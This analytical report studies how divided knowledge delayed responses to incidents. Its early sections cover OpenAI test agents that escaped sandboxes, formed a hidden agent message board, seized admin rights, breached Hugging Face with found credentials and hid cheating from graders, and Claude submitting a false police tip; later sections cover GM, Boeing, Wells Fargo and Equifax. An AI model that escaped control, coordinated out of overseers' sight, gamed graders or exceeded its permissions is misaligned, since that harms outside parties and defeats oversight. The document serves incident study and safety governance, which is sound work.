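In July 2026 two OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's computers to look for the answers. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, includes a timeline that shows much of what people at the company knew beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report by saying that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. OpenAI failed to notice some warnings and noticed others without acting on them.

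### From the first notes to the breach

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes without direct internet access and without the filters its products use to block dangerous requests. Agents in the sandboxes fetched software tools from a shared store inside the company.

In May, some agents in training runs couldn't finish their tasks because a file was missing. One left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. Others found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed both an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report does not name the team or describe what it did next.

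On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They apparently didn't notice that agents had gained administrator rights over the store the evening before. The agents kept these rights until 4 July, when their heavy use crashed the store.

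The next day responders found the takeover. Over 5 and 6 July they rebuilt the store, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time.

Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had got back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw and set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they used login details they had found online to enter Hugging Face's systems, took control of parts of them and downloaded four private code repositories.

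| People at OpenAI | What they had learned by 6 July | What they apparently didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The team that noticed activity in late May | Agents were using the board, and some had reached the internet | How far agents would get in June |
| On-call responders, 27 June | Agents in a cybersecurity test were using the board and trying to reach other systems | That agents already had administrator rights |
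| Responders, 5 and 6 July | Agents had taken over the store | How much they knew about May is unclear |
| Leaders of detection and response | The store had been compromised | That the board existed, or why it mattered |

The oddest gap is between the second and last rows. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders of their own function seem not to have known about it nine days later. One possible explanation is that leaders heard there was "no need to stop the run" but didn't hear about the observation behind that conclusion, much as engineers' doubts disappeared from NASA's launch reviews. But "not apparent" could also mean that leaders received the finding and didn't see why it mattered.

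Outsiders can't easily settle this. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review starts after the warnings. Other outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were assisting OpenAI's lawyers, which may keep some of their findings confidential. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company's report for including none of its employees' reasoning. This omission is serious because the on-call staff's reasons on 27 June would show whether they lacked a fact or misjudged the ones they had.

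### What pooling the facts on 6 July would have changed

To someone who knew only about the takeover, it looked like the result of a flaw in one piece of software. The right response to such a flaw is to fix it, rebuild the store and tell the software's maker, and OpenAI did all three within two days.

The observations from May suggested a different problem. Agents had been looking for ways out for at least six weeks, in training as well as in tests, and had been passing on what they found. OpenAI later established that the agents that started the new board on 8 July had been trained while the old board and the internet access existed. They had probably picked up the habit during that training, in which case rebuilding the store could not remove it. If the people who saw the activity in May and the people cleaning up in July had shared what they knew with each other, they might have worked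 this out before the tests resumed.

Pooling information would not have revealed the second flaw, but OpenAI didn't need to know about the flaw to guard against it. On 20 July the company blocked the sandboxes' access to the store and initially cut off all their outgoing connections. These measures work whichever flaw the agents might find next, and OpenAI could have taken them two weeks earlier. It could also have kept the tests switched off while it investigated.

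Whether a pause seemed worthwhile would have depended on how likely another escape looked. To use invented numbers, if an escape is ten times as bad as a week's delay, a week's pause is worthwhile when the chance of an escape that week is above 10%. Someone who thinks the problem was a single flaw, now fixed, might put that chance at 5% and should carry on, while someone who knows about the previous six weeks might put it at 40% and should pause. The facts from May therefore didn't need to be conclusive to change the decision.

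Pooling the information would have made a pause much more likely, but I wouldn't assume it would have produced one. The responders on 27 June already had much of the information, including the message board, and they advised letting the run continue. OpenAI also resumed testing two days after finding that agents had administrator rights over one of its systems, a discovery that should have alarmed even someone who had never heard of the board. OpenAI writes only that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further.

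### Three days of not connecting the events

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. (The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.)

Nobody at OpenAI knew at this point that its agents had been on the internet the week before. But some staff knew that agents had taken over an internal system two weeks earlier, and some knew that agents had reached the internet in May. Anyone who knew both facts would have had good reason to check whether the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. It is unclear whether the people who contacted Hugging Face knew either fact.

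On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, this time about odd account activity. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found login details for Hugging Face in the agents' files and contacted the company so it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to an attack on its own systems. The two companies had been investigating different parts of the same incident, and Hugging Face also reported that it had found the address of OpenAI's software store during its investigation.

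Connecting the events on 17 July would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier, but it might have prevented some damage to OpenAI. The tests were still running, and on 19 July agents used stolen credentials to read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI.

### What nobody at OpenAI knew

Some of the most useful facts were in OpenAI's records, but no one had read them. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI has long used automated monitors to check that reasoning for problems. The monitors mainly covered the company's internal coding agents and did not cover research runs such as these tests.

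After the breach, OpenAI reviewed millions of runs from training and testing. In one of the training runs for the main model involved, agents had increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch, and the scoring system sometimes rewarded them for it. In other cases, agents that had cheated tried to tamper with their outputs to hide it from the automated grader, and said so explicitly in their written reasoning.

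The review also found that much of the behaviour likely arose because agents trained not to give up spent a long time looking for other ways to complete tasks they couldn't solve honestly. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and the test's creators believe some tasks are impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

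A meeting on 6 July could not have revealed these facts, because nobody there had opened the logs that contained them. The remedy is for a person or a program to read the logs.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company improved its search methods after learning what these agents had done, and a monitor should do well on a case its makers have already studied. Even if the estimate is right, the alert might have come several days after 6 July, and the information staff already had was available before then.

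### The warnings that reached executives

On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach. The employees worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to the article, which DT Next also carried. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

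If this is accurate, the executives had been told that nobody was monitoring closely enough, and they decided not to spend the time. Nothing in the article suggests that the emails mentioned the message board or any escape, so the executives may not have known about either. They had the authority to accept the risk, and better communication between teams would not have changed their decision.

The decision also helped create the ignorance described above. If OpenAI had extended its monitoring to research runs in the spring, someone would probably have seen agents probing their surroundings well before July. But the warning was general, and executives at a company that size presumably hear many requests for more safeguards. A few transcripts of agents trying to escape would have been harder to dismiss, but the employees were unlikely to have any without better monitoring.

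OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development. In the quoted reply, he doesn't dispute that the emails were sent or the account of how executives answered them.

The *Times*, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, saw the messages, so its story doesn't rely only on the employees' memories. The newspaper did not name the executives who received the emails. Employees told it that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

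Outsiders also had trouble getting through. Patrick Wardle, who works at a nonprofit that studies security risks, reported a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' chats on a compromised device. He told the *Times* that his report stalled in the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They were responsive, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

### Triggers, owners and decision rights

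OpenAI's report attributes part of the slow response to the difficulty of classifying the problem. An agent leaving notes for other agents is not obviously a security incident, since no outsider is attacking, and it doesn't look like a traditional safety incident either. Judging it may take people from security, safety, alignment and training, and each team can reasonably assume that another is responsible.

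The company is therefore adding rules for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for safety incidents. The first part is a list of escalation triggers, behaviours that staff must report, with a set response for each level of severity. Examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The team in May and the responders in June both saw behaviour of this kind. Under such a rule, they would not have had to decide whether a message board was important enough to mention.

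OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must take part in a response. The report lists teams and functions as owners and names no individuals.

In the third part, on decision rights, OpenAI will clarify who can stop a run, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders or approve a restart. The last right may matter most, because if one person had to sign off on a restart, that person would have a reason to ask what else was known. The on-call staff gave advice on 27 June, but it is unclear who had the final say, or who approved resuming the tests on 7 July.

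OpenAI lists all this under the heading "Changes made", but most of the text is about what it "will" do or "is developing". The company has already extended the new monitoring to reinforcement learning runs and tests of its frontier models, with the half-hour deadlines described in the first section. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

Triggers also have weaknesses. They can only cover behaviour that somebody has thought of, and few people would have thought of a message board before May. If they go off too often, staff may get used to waiving them, as NASA's booster manager did with the launch constraint. They also treat events one at a time, and the important information here was that similar things had happened in May, June and July. OpenAI would therefore also need a shared record where a responder can look up what a model, or earlier versions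 of it, had done.

In September, within months of the breach, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review found other cases that had gone undetected. The company paused training of its most advanced models, then announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. In that case, at least, a staff warning reached the people who decide on releases and changed what they did.

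### The false police tip

Anthropic's incident was much milder. On 18 July the company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never forwarded to police.

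Claude's instructions had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Whoever wrote them had evidently not considered forms where a made-up example could do harm.

Police say that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. The company notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Nearly all of the delay was in detection. Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the tip was sent, and there is no sign that anyone at the company knew about it for the first 72. During the remaining nine days, Anthropic knew about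 the tip but had not told the police. It was carrying out technical checks before notifying them, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), which gives the date of the notice as 8 October.

Anthropic was searching its records for most of those 72 days. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The review first covered cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and later expanded to tests on live websites. This order was sensible, because a model that breaks into a company's systems is more dangerous than one that fills in a form, but it meant that the review reached the police tip later.

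The early searches also had gaps. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, but the AI agents used to find relevant transcripts missed a set of them. Anthropic noticed this in August, while gathering material to share with METR, and discovered a fourth case from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first pass over about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.

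The larger search found no other case as serious as the first four. It is unclear whether the transcript of the police tip was among the 481 million. If it was, it could easily have gone unflagged, since Claude was allowed on that website and a false tip is less serious than a break-in.

Divided information explains little of this delay, because no team at Anthropic is known to have had the fact and failed to pass it on. The police had a copy too, in the website's tip records, and hadn't noticed it either. A partition could have played a smaller part if the people who set up the web-page task knew that Claude could submit real forms and the people planning the review didn't, but there is no evidence of this.

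Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that disclosed the tip, describes several other cases of Claude doing things it shouldn't have on real websites. In one, a researcher at the company was using Claude when it got data from a state agency's website without paying the fee. The researcher would have been better placed than anyone to notice, but may have seen only the answer, not how Claude obtained it.

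According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic had already introduced a real-time filter. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets onto the internet, the filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The filter probably would not have stopped the false tip, because Claude was supposed to be online. In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work. This restriction would have prevented the tip, but Anthropic can't keep it in place indefinitely if it wants to know how its models behave on real websites before customers use them there.

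## How audit and review failed in other organisations

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the main account of their own incident. Lawyers or congressional staff investigated four older failures, at a car maker, an aircraft maker, a bank and a credit bureau, by searching records and questioning people involved. Their reports show more fully who knew which facts, although some of the investigators had interests of their own.

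### General Motors' ignition switch

In the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars sold by General Motors (GM), a heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn the ignition key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the power steering and power brakes failed, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM left the problem uncorrected for 11 years before recalling about 2.6 million cars in 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. GM had linked 13 deaths to the defect by then, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

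GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it took so long to recall the Cobalt. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told senators that a single engineer had approved an ignition switch far below GM's own specification. The people who later investigated the Cobalt didn't know this until 2013. GM's engineers knew from the start that the cars stalled, but they did not consider stalling a safety issue. Those who examined the problem in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags, so they debated whether each possible repair was worth its cost.

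Other people at GM presumably knew how the airbags worked, since the company designed the cars. GM even had a committee that included engineers from different vehicle systems so that someone would notice if a fault in one part affected another, as Valukas (2014) explains in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*. On 28 February 2005, GM told its dealers that the key could turn by accident and stall the car, and that customers should take unnecessary items off their key rings. The next day, the committee received a presentation with two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

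GM had told thousands of dealers about the stalling and put it before the right mix of experts, but it had presented the problem as a nuisance to customers. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that the problem received less attention once GM had classified it this way. Specialists are less likely to uncover a hidden danger if they have been asked to discuss convenience.

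In 2006 Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer who had approved the switch, authorised a stronger one without changing the part number. This misled investigators for years. Crash data improved markedly from the 2008 model year, but investigators believed that all the cars had the same switch, so the improvement seemed to be evidence that the switch was not the cause. When one of them asked DeGiorgio whether he had changed it, he said no. An AI developer could create the same confusion by altering a model and keeping its name, since reviewers would then compare test results and incidents from two different models without knowing it.

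In March 2007 staff at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, asked GM about Cobalt airbags that had failed to inflate. The GM team that looked for root causes decided not to pursue the matter. An investigator who worked with the legal department kept a chart of the crashes, and little else happened until 2009, according to Valukas's testimony in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). The regulator's information was also partitioned. Car makers reported warning data in 23 broad categories, and reports on this one defect were spread across "engine", "airbags" and "other".

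People outside GM connected the switch to the airbags as early as 2007. Their crash investigations were in GM's files, but nobody read them until 2013, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. ACC Docket, a magazine for American in-house lawyers, points out that these lawyers don't personally review every document in every claim, which may be one reason the investigations went unread. It adds that junior lawyers tend to stay within the normal chain of command unless nearly certain that a problem exists.

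Divided knowledge explains less of the delay after 2011. By then, GM staff knew that there was a pattern of airbag failures and that the switch might be to blame, and outside lawyers had warned that a jury might punish the company for its inaction, but the investigation still lacked direction. In 2013 an expert working for a dead driver's family took two switches apart and saw that they differed, which GM's investigators had not thought to do in years. GM then took another 10 months to order a recall. A company document, *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014), put the cost of recalling the first 778,563 cars at $41.3 million, or about $53 each.

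### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed within five months, killing 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, a new function that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and it could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. It could activate repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor.

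The documents that safety assessors used did not keep up with changes to the plane's design. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review of the plane's approval by an international panel of regulators called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as the design changed. It also found that the papers Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. An assessor could therefore carefully review a version of the function that Boeing had since changed. Red teams face the same problem when they test early snapshots of an AI model that later changes.

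The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft, delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, and that the employees had faced "undue pressures", according to AIN (2019), an aviation news service. Because they worked inside the company, these employees could in principle see more than any government inspector, but they depended on Boeing for their careers.

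Some people within Boeing were also working from old information. Mark Forkner, the plane's chief technical pilot, dealt with the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn. In November 2016, months after the redesign, he discovered in a simulator that MCAS now operated at low speed, and told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. (Prosecutors later accused him of concealing the discovery from the FAA, but a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.)

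The manager who approved the redesign told House investigators that he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He also said he was unaware of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a result the pilot called catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds.

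The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) treats Boeing's failure to give the FAA this test result as part of a "culture of concealment". The case therefore involves two kinds of failure. The outdated assessments resemble the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA, but better circulation of documents would not prevent a company from withholding a bad test result from its regulator.

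Soon after the first crash, Boeing and the FAA understood that MCAS had been involved. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. Despite knowing this, the FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months after that estimate.

### Wells Fargo's false accounts

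Employees at the American bank Wells Fargo opened as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers had not authorised. In 2016, the bank agreed to pay regulators $185 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. Branch managers received frequent rankings of their sales, and many employees thought they would lose their jobs if they missed their targets.

Wells Fargo is the best documented of the four cases, because the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the bank's independent directors traced what each department knew. The sales abuses took place in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. Nearly every department that was supposed to check on the division had part of the evidence.

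| Department | What it had | What it did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Investigations | Allegations, case results and dismissals | Warned about the cause in 2004; later written reports gave figures without causes |
| Human resources | Records of dismissals, staff turnover and pay | Did not combine them |
| Legal | Employees' claims and lawsuits | Handled each case and estimated the cost |
| Corporate Risk | Complaints of sales pressure from 2012; the number of dismissals | Relied on the Community Bank to fix the problem |
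| Internal audit | Misconduct data and a written warning in 2012 | Rated the controls "Effective" |

The earliest and most complete warning came in August 2004, when an Internal Investigations manager at Wells Fargo reported that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared for their jobs if they didn't. The manager recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping sales goals, and pointed out that two other banks had far fewer dismissals for cheating after changing their incentives. The chief auditor received the report, but a task force memo to two senior executives that December left out its content, and the directors found no evidence that it went any further. The bank announced the end of its product sales goals 12 years after the report.

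Internal audit had plenty of access to information about the misconduct. Its staff sat on committees that discussed it, and they prepared summaries of it for the board's audit committee. In July 2012 the head of corporate security emailed senior auditors about "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters". The auditors did not follow up, and one of them assumed that the sender was dealing with it.

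The auditors could see so much and still be satisfied because they tested whether the Community Bank detected cheating, investigated it and dismissed the culprits. It did, so they rated the process "Effective". By this standard, a growing number of dismissals was reassuring, because it showed that the controls were catching people. The auditors considered it the business's job to ask why so many employees were cheating. When they reviewed pay plans in 2012, they mainly read the plan documents and did not interview bankers about how the plans affected them. They rated the division's culture "Strong" in both 2013 and 2014.

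Information spread unevenly within the bank. The chief operational risk officer knew that about 1,000 employees a year were losing their jobs over sales violations, and thought this a small number for such a large division. Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer, was alarmed when he learned the figure at a meeting in April 2014, after she had left the bank.

The board took longer to find out. In May 2015, after Los Angeles had sued the bank, the board's Risk Committee asked for dismissal figures, and the chief executive, John Stumpf, told the staff drafting the presentation to include them. A draft said that about 1% of employees in the regional bank had lost their jobs over such violations in 2013 and 2014, but someone deleted the sentence during a conference call. The directors' report says this was most likely because the Community Bank's risk officer called the number unreliable and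 the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, backed her. Instead, the committee heard of 230 dismissals from one investigation, about 9% of the 2,522 departures that Internal Investigations had counted for 2013 and 2014.

The directors came away thinking the problem was largely confined to Southern California. They learned the five-year total of about 5,300 from the September 2016 settlement. But the board had known since February 2014 that sales practices were a serious risk, and the Risk Committee had found Tolstedt's presentations evasive. The report concedes that the directors should have insisted on more detail. Stumpf knew about the misconduct for years and blamed a few bad employees, so his was mostly a failure of judgement.

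The Community Bank also obstructed other departments. After a regional head raised concerns with Loughlin in 2012 about unrealistic sales goals, Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him. Loughlin called the instruction ridiculous, but he had no authority to change the division's goals. Tolstedt's lawyers rejected the report's findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017).

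### Equifax's unpatched software

Equifax collects financial data on consumers and sells credit reports. In 2017 hackers stole personal information on 148 million people, more than half of all American adults, according to the House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018). They got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, a common piece of web software.

In early March 2017, the makers of Struts, a software framework, announced a security flaw in it. On 9 March, Equifax's security staff followed the documented procedure and emailed more than 400 people, telling them to install the fix within 48 hours. A Senate subcommittee found in 2019 that the developer who knew Equifax's old system for handling consumer disputes ran on Struts was not on the mailing list. His manager received the email but didn't forward it. Security staff scanned the network for vulnerable software but missed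 the system. Hackers entered it on 13 May, about nine weeks after the deadline.

At Equifax, one group knew that Struts was dangerous and another knew where the company used it, which is a small, clear example of a partition. A complete list of the company's software would have let the first group find the system that used Struts without the second group's help.

The hackers stayed until late July because another control had lapsed. A device meant to inspect traffic from the system had not done so for 19 months because its security certificate had expired. Staff noticed the suspicious traffic soon after they renewed the certificate.

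Internal audit had already identified much of this weakness. In 2015 it found more than 8,500 known flaws that staff had not fixed by their deadlines, and reported that the company had no full inventory of its equipment and software. Equifax began some improvements but never did a follow-up audit to check whether they worked. It is unclear how much of the 2015 audit the chief executive saw. The chief security officer reported to the head of the legal department, while the staff who had to install the fixes worked for the chief information officer, so nobody below the chief executive had authority over both.

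Equifax dismissed a senior manager for not forwarding the March email, although nobody had told him to. Punishing one of more than 400 recipients would do little to fix a system that depended on everyone reading and relaying such emails.

### Where the information stopped

| Organisation | Main partition | What the reviewers could see | What leaders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | Between engineers who studied stalls and people who studied airbags | The company's files contained the answer by 2007 | Top executives reportedly nothing until the recall; critics dispute this |
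| Boeing | Between the designers of MCAS and those assessing its safety | Outdated or incomplete documents | The manager who approved the redesign says he lacked key details |
| Wells Fargo | Between the Community Bank and the rest of the company | Internal audit had the data and an explicit warning | The chief executive knew of misconduct; directors lacked the totals |
| Equifax | Between security staff and the people who ran the software | Internal audit had found the weakness in 2015 | Unclear |

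Wells Fargo and Equifax are the two companies where internal audit's role is well documented, and lack of access doesn't explain its failure at either. Wells Fargo's auditors had the evidence but asked too narrow a question. At Equifax, nobody made sure that the company acted on what the auditors found, even though they had asked the right question. Boeing is the clearest case of reviewers who lacked current information about what they were reviewing. A later section covers whether internal audit generally reduces failures.

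All four failures also continued after important people had enough information to act. GM suspected the switch for more than two years before the recall, the FAA had its crash estimate, Wells Fargo's board had sales practices on its list of serious risks, and Equifax had its own audit. Removing the partitions would probably have shortened these failures, but it might not have prevented them.

At GM and Wells Fargo, much of the harm came from labelling a serious problem as a small one. GM called stalling an inconvenience, and Wells Fargo's control departments thought of false accounts as minor infractions that harmed no customer. People who accepted these labels had no reason to look for related facts elsewhere. Similarly, before the *Challenger* launch, engineers stopped worrying about O-ring damage once it had become an "acceptable risk".

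### Investigators with something at stake

The claim that senior executives didn't know is convenient for them, and the companies commissioned two of the reports. Valukas worked for GM's board. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to him that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges". The group said he had left out documents showing that GM's highest levels of management regarded stalling as a safety defect. If so, much of the GM case would be an example of bad judgement rather than divided knowledge. GM's chairman maintained that the new chief executive, Mary Barra, and two other executives had learned of the defect only after the recall decision, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. At the House hearing, Representative Diana DeGette pointed out that at least one executive who had worked on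 the switch problem reported directly to Barra.

The four directors who ran the Wells Fargo investigation included the board's chair and the chair of its Risk Committee, according to a California State Assembly paper. Their report portrays the Risk Committee chair as the director who pressed management hardest. That may be accurate, but he was helping to judge events he had taken part in. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a critique on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes such reports as only nominally independent.

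The lawyers were also unable to interview three important witnesses, who all declined: Tolstedt, the head of Internal Investigations, and the Community Bank's former head of human resources. The participants in the May 2015 call whom they did interview all claimed not to remember why the 1% figure had disappeared.

Congressional staff working for the majority party wrote the Boeing and Equifax reports. They had less reason to protect the companies but some reason to write a dramatic report. In *What the Next Congress Should Do to Prevent a Recurrence* (2018), the minority Democratic staffs of the House Oversight and Science committees agreed that the Equifax investigation had confirmed earlier findings about the breach and objected mainly to the lack of reforms. The facts about who knew what at Equifax are therefore fairly solid.

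### How hindsight changes the evidence

Knowing that a disaster happened can lead even an honest investigator to think that employees should have seen it coming, when the evidence at the time was weak. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this effect, called hindsight bias, in a 1975 experiment. He gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had turned out. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to judge as if they didn't know.

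Investigators who know the outcome also know where to search. Valukas's team could use software to pick out relevant documents from 41 million because the team already knew that the switch mattered. A GM engineer in 2005 could not narrow the search this way. Barra told the House that a car has 30,000 parts. If only one part in 1,000 had a complaint on file that looked as serious as the stalling did then, an engineer would have had 30 such complaints to consider for each model, while the investigators later had to follow only one.

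Wells Fargo's dismissal rate of 1% also looks damning now, but several executives who knew it at the time weren't worried. Judging whether they were careless would require knowing the rate at similar banks.

Some people identified these problems beforehand, so hindsight doesn't fully explain why they look obvious now. The outsiders who linked GM's switch to its airbags in 2007 had far less information than GM. The Wells Fargo manager identified the cause and a remedy in 2004, and Equifax's auditors described the company's poor patching two years before the breach. These documents are much better evidence than an investigator's later reconstruction that the companies could have known. But they don't show how many equally confident warnings in the same files were wrong.

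### The companies that nobody investigated

Selection bias is harder to deal with. Investigators study companies that had disasters, so their reports can't show how common scattered warnings are in companies that didn't. Suppose 10 of 1,000 companies suffer a disaster and investigators find scattered warnings in nine of the 10. How strongly this links scattered warnings to disasters depends on how many of the other 990 companies also had them, as the following invented figures show.

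| | Disaster | No disaster | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If 80% of the other companies have scattered warnings** | | | |
| Companies with them | 9 | 792 | 1.1% |
| Companies without them | 1 | 198 | 0.5% |
| **If 10% of the other companies have scattered warnings** | | | |
| Companies with them | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |
| Companies without them | 1 | 891 | 0.1% |

In the first situation, a company with scattered warnings is about twice as likely to have a disaster as one without them, but its risk is still barely above the average of 1%. In the second, such a company is about 74 times as likely to have one. Someone who reads only the 10 disaster reports would see the same thing in both situations.

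A fair comparison would match each failed company with others of similar size that did equally dangerous work and avoided disaster. Researchers would have to search both groups' records equally thoroughly and use the same definition of a warning. Ideally, the people rating the warnings wouldn't know which companies had failed. Researchers would also need to record warnings that staff pursued and found to be false, since pursuing every warning takes time and money.

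The main obstacle to comparing failed companies with others is that a company without a disaster has no reason to let outsiders read millions of its documents, so researchers have mostly used information that is easier to get. In 1996 the accounting scholar Mark Beasley compared 75 companies that had committed financial statement fraud with 75 similar companies that had no known fraud. The companies with no known fraud had a larger share of outside directors on their boards. The comparison avoids the mistake of looking only at failures, but board membership reveals little about who inside a company knew what. Some of the comparison companies may also have committed undiscovered fraud.

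In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, instead studied air traffic control, nuclear power and aircraft carriers, which had few serious accidents given how dangerous the work was. The group described habits such as constant communication and letting the person with the most expertise decide in an emergency, whatever their rank. But studying only successes has the same flaw as studying only failures, because organisations that failed may have had these habits too.

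A researcher who measures danger by counting recorded warnings could also rank the safest organisations as the worst. Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units in a 1996 study and found that units with more open, better-regarded leadership had higher rates of detected medication errors. The most likely reason is that their nurses were more willing to report mistakes.

The Equifax case suggests a more practical comparison. Many organisations used Struts and could read the same public announcement of its vulnerability in March 2017, so researchers could compare how many days those with a complete software inventory took to repair it with how many days the others took. Measuring repair time would test one specific partition without waiting for disasters.

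A single company could run a similar check on itself by drawing a random sample of old warnings, including ones that came to nothing, and tracing how far each was passed on and who decided to drop it. An AI developer could do this with alerts from its monitoring systems. It would need to choose the sample before looking at what happened after each alert, or it would study only the ones that had become well known.

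## Separate review teams or safety staff inside development teams

Boeing's own employees checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, and they came under pressure. Wells Fargo's central risk staff worked outside the division that ran the branches but relied on it to fix its own problem. AI developers have to choose between similar arrangements. In 2026 OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to its researchers, while Anthropic kept a team whose job includes criticising its colleagues' safety evidence.

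### The argument for a separate team

The argument has three premises:

1. The people who build a model gain from its release.
2. People who stand to gain from a conclusion judge the evidence for it less fairly, even when they try to be fair.
3. A separate review team doesn't stand to gain.

If all three are true, the separate team should judge the same evidence more reliably.

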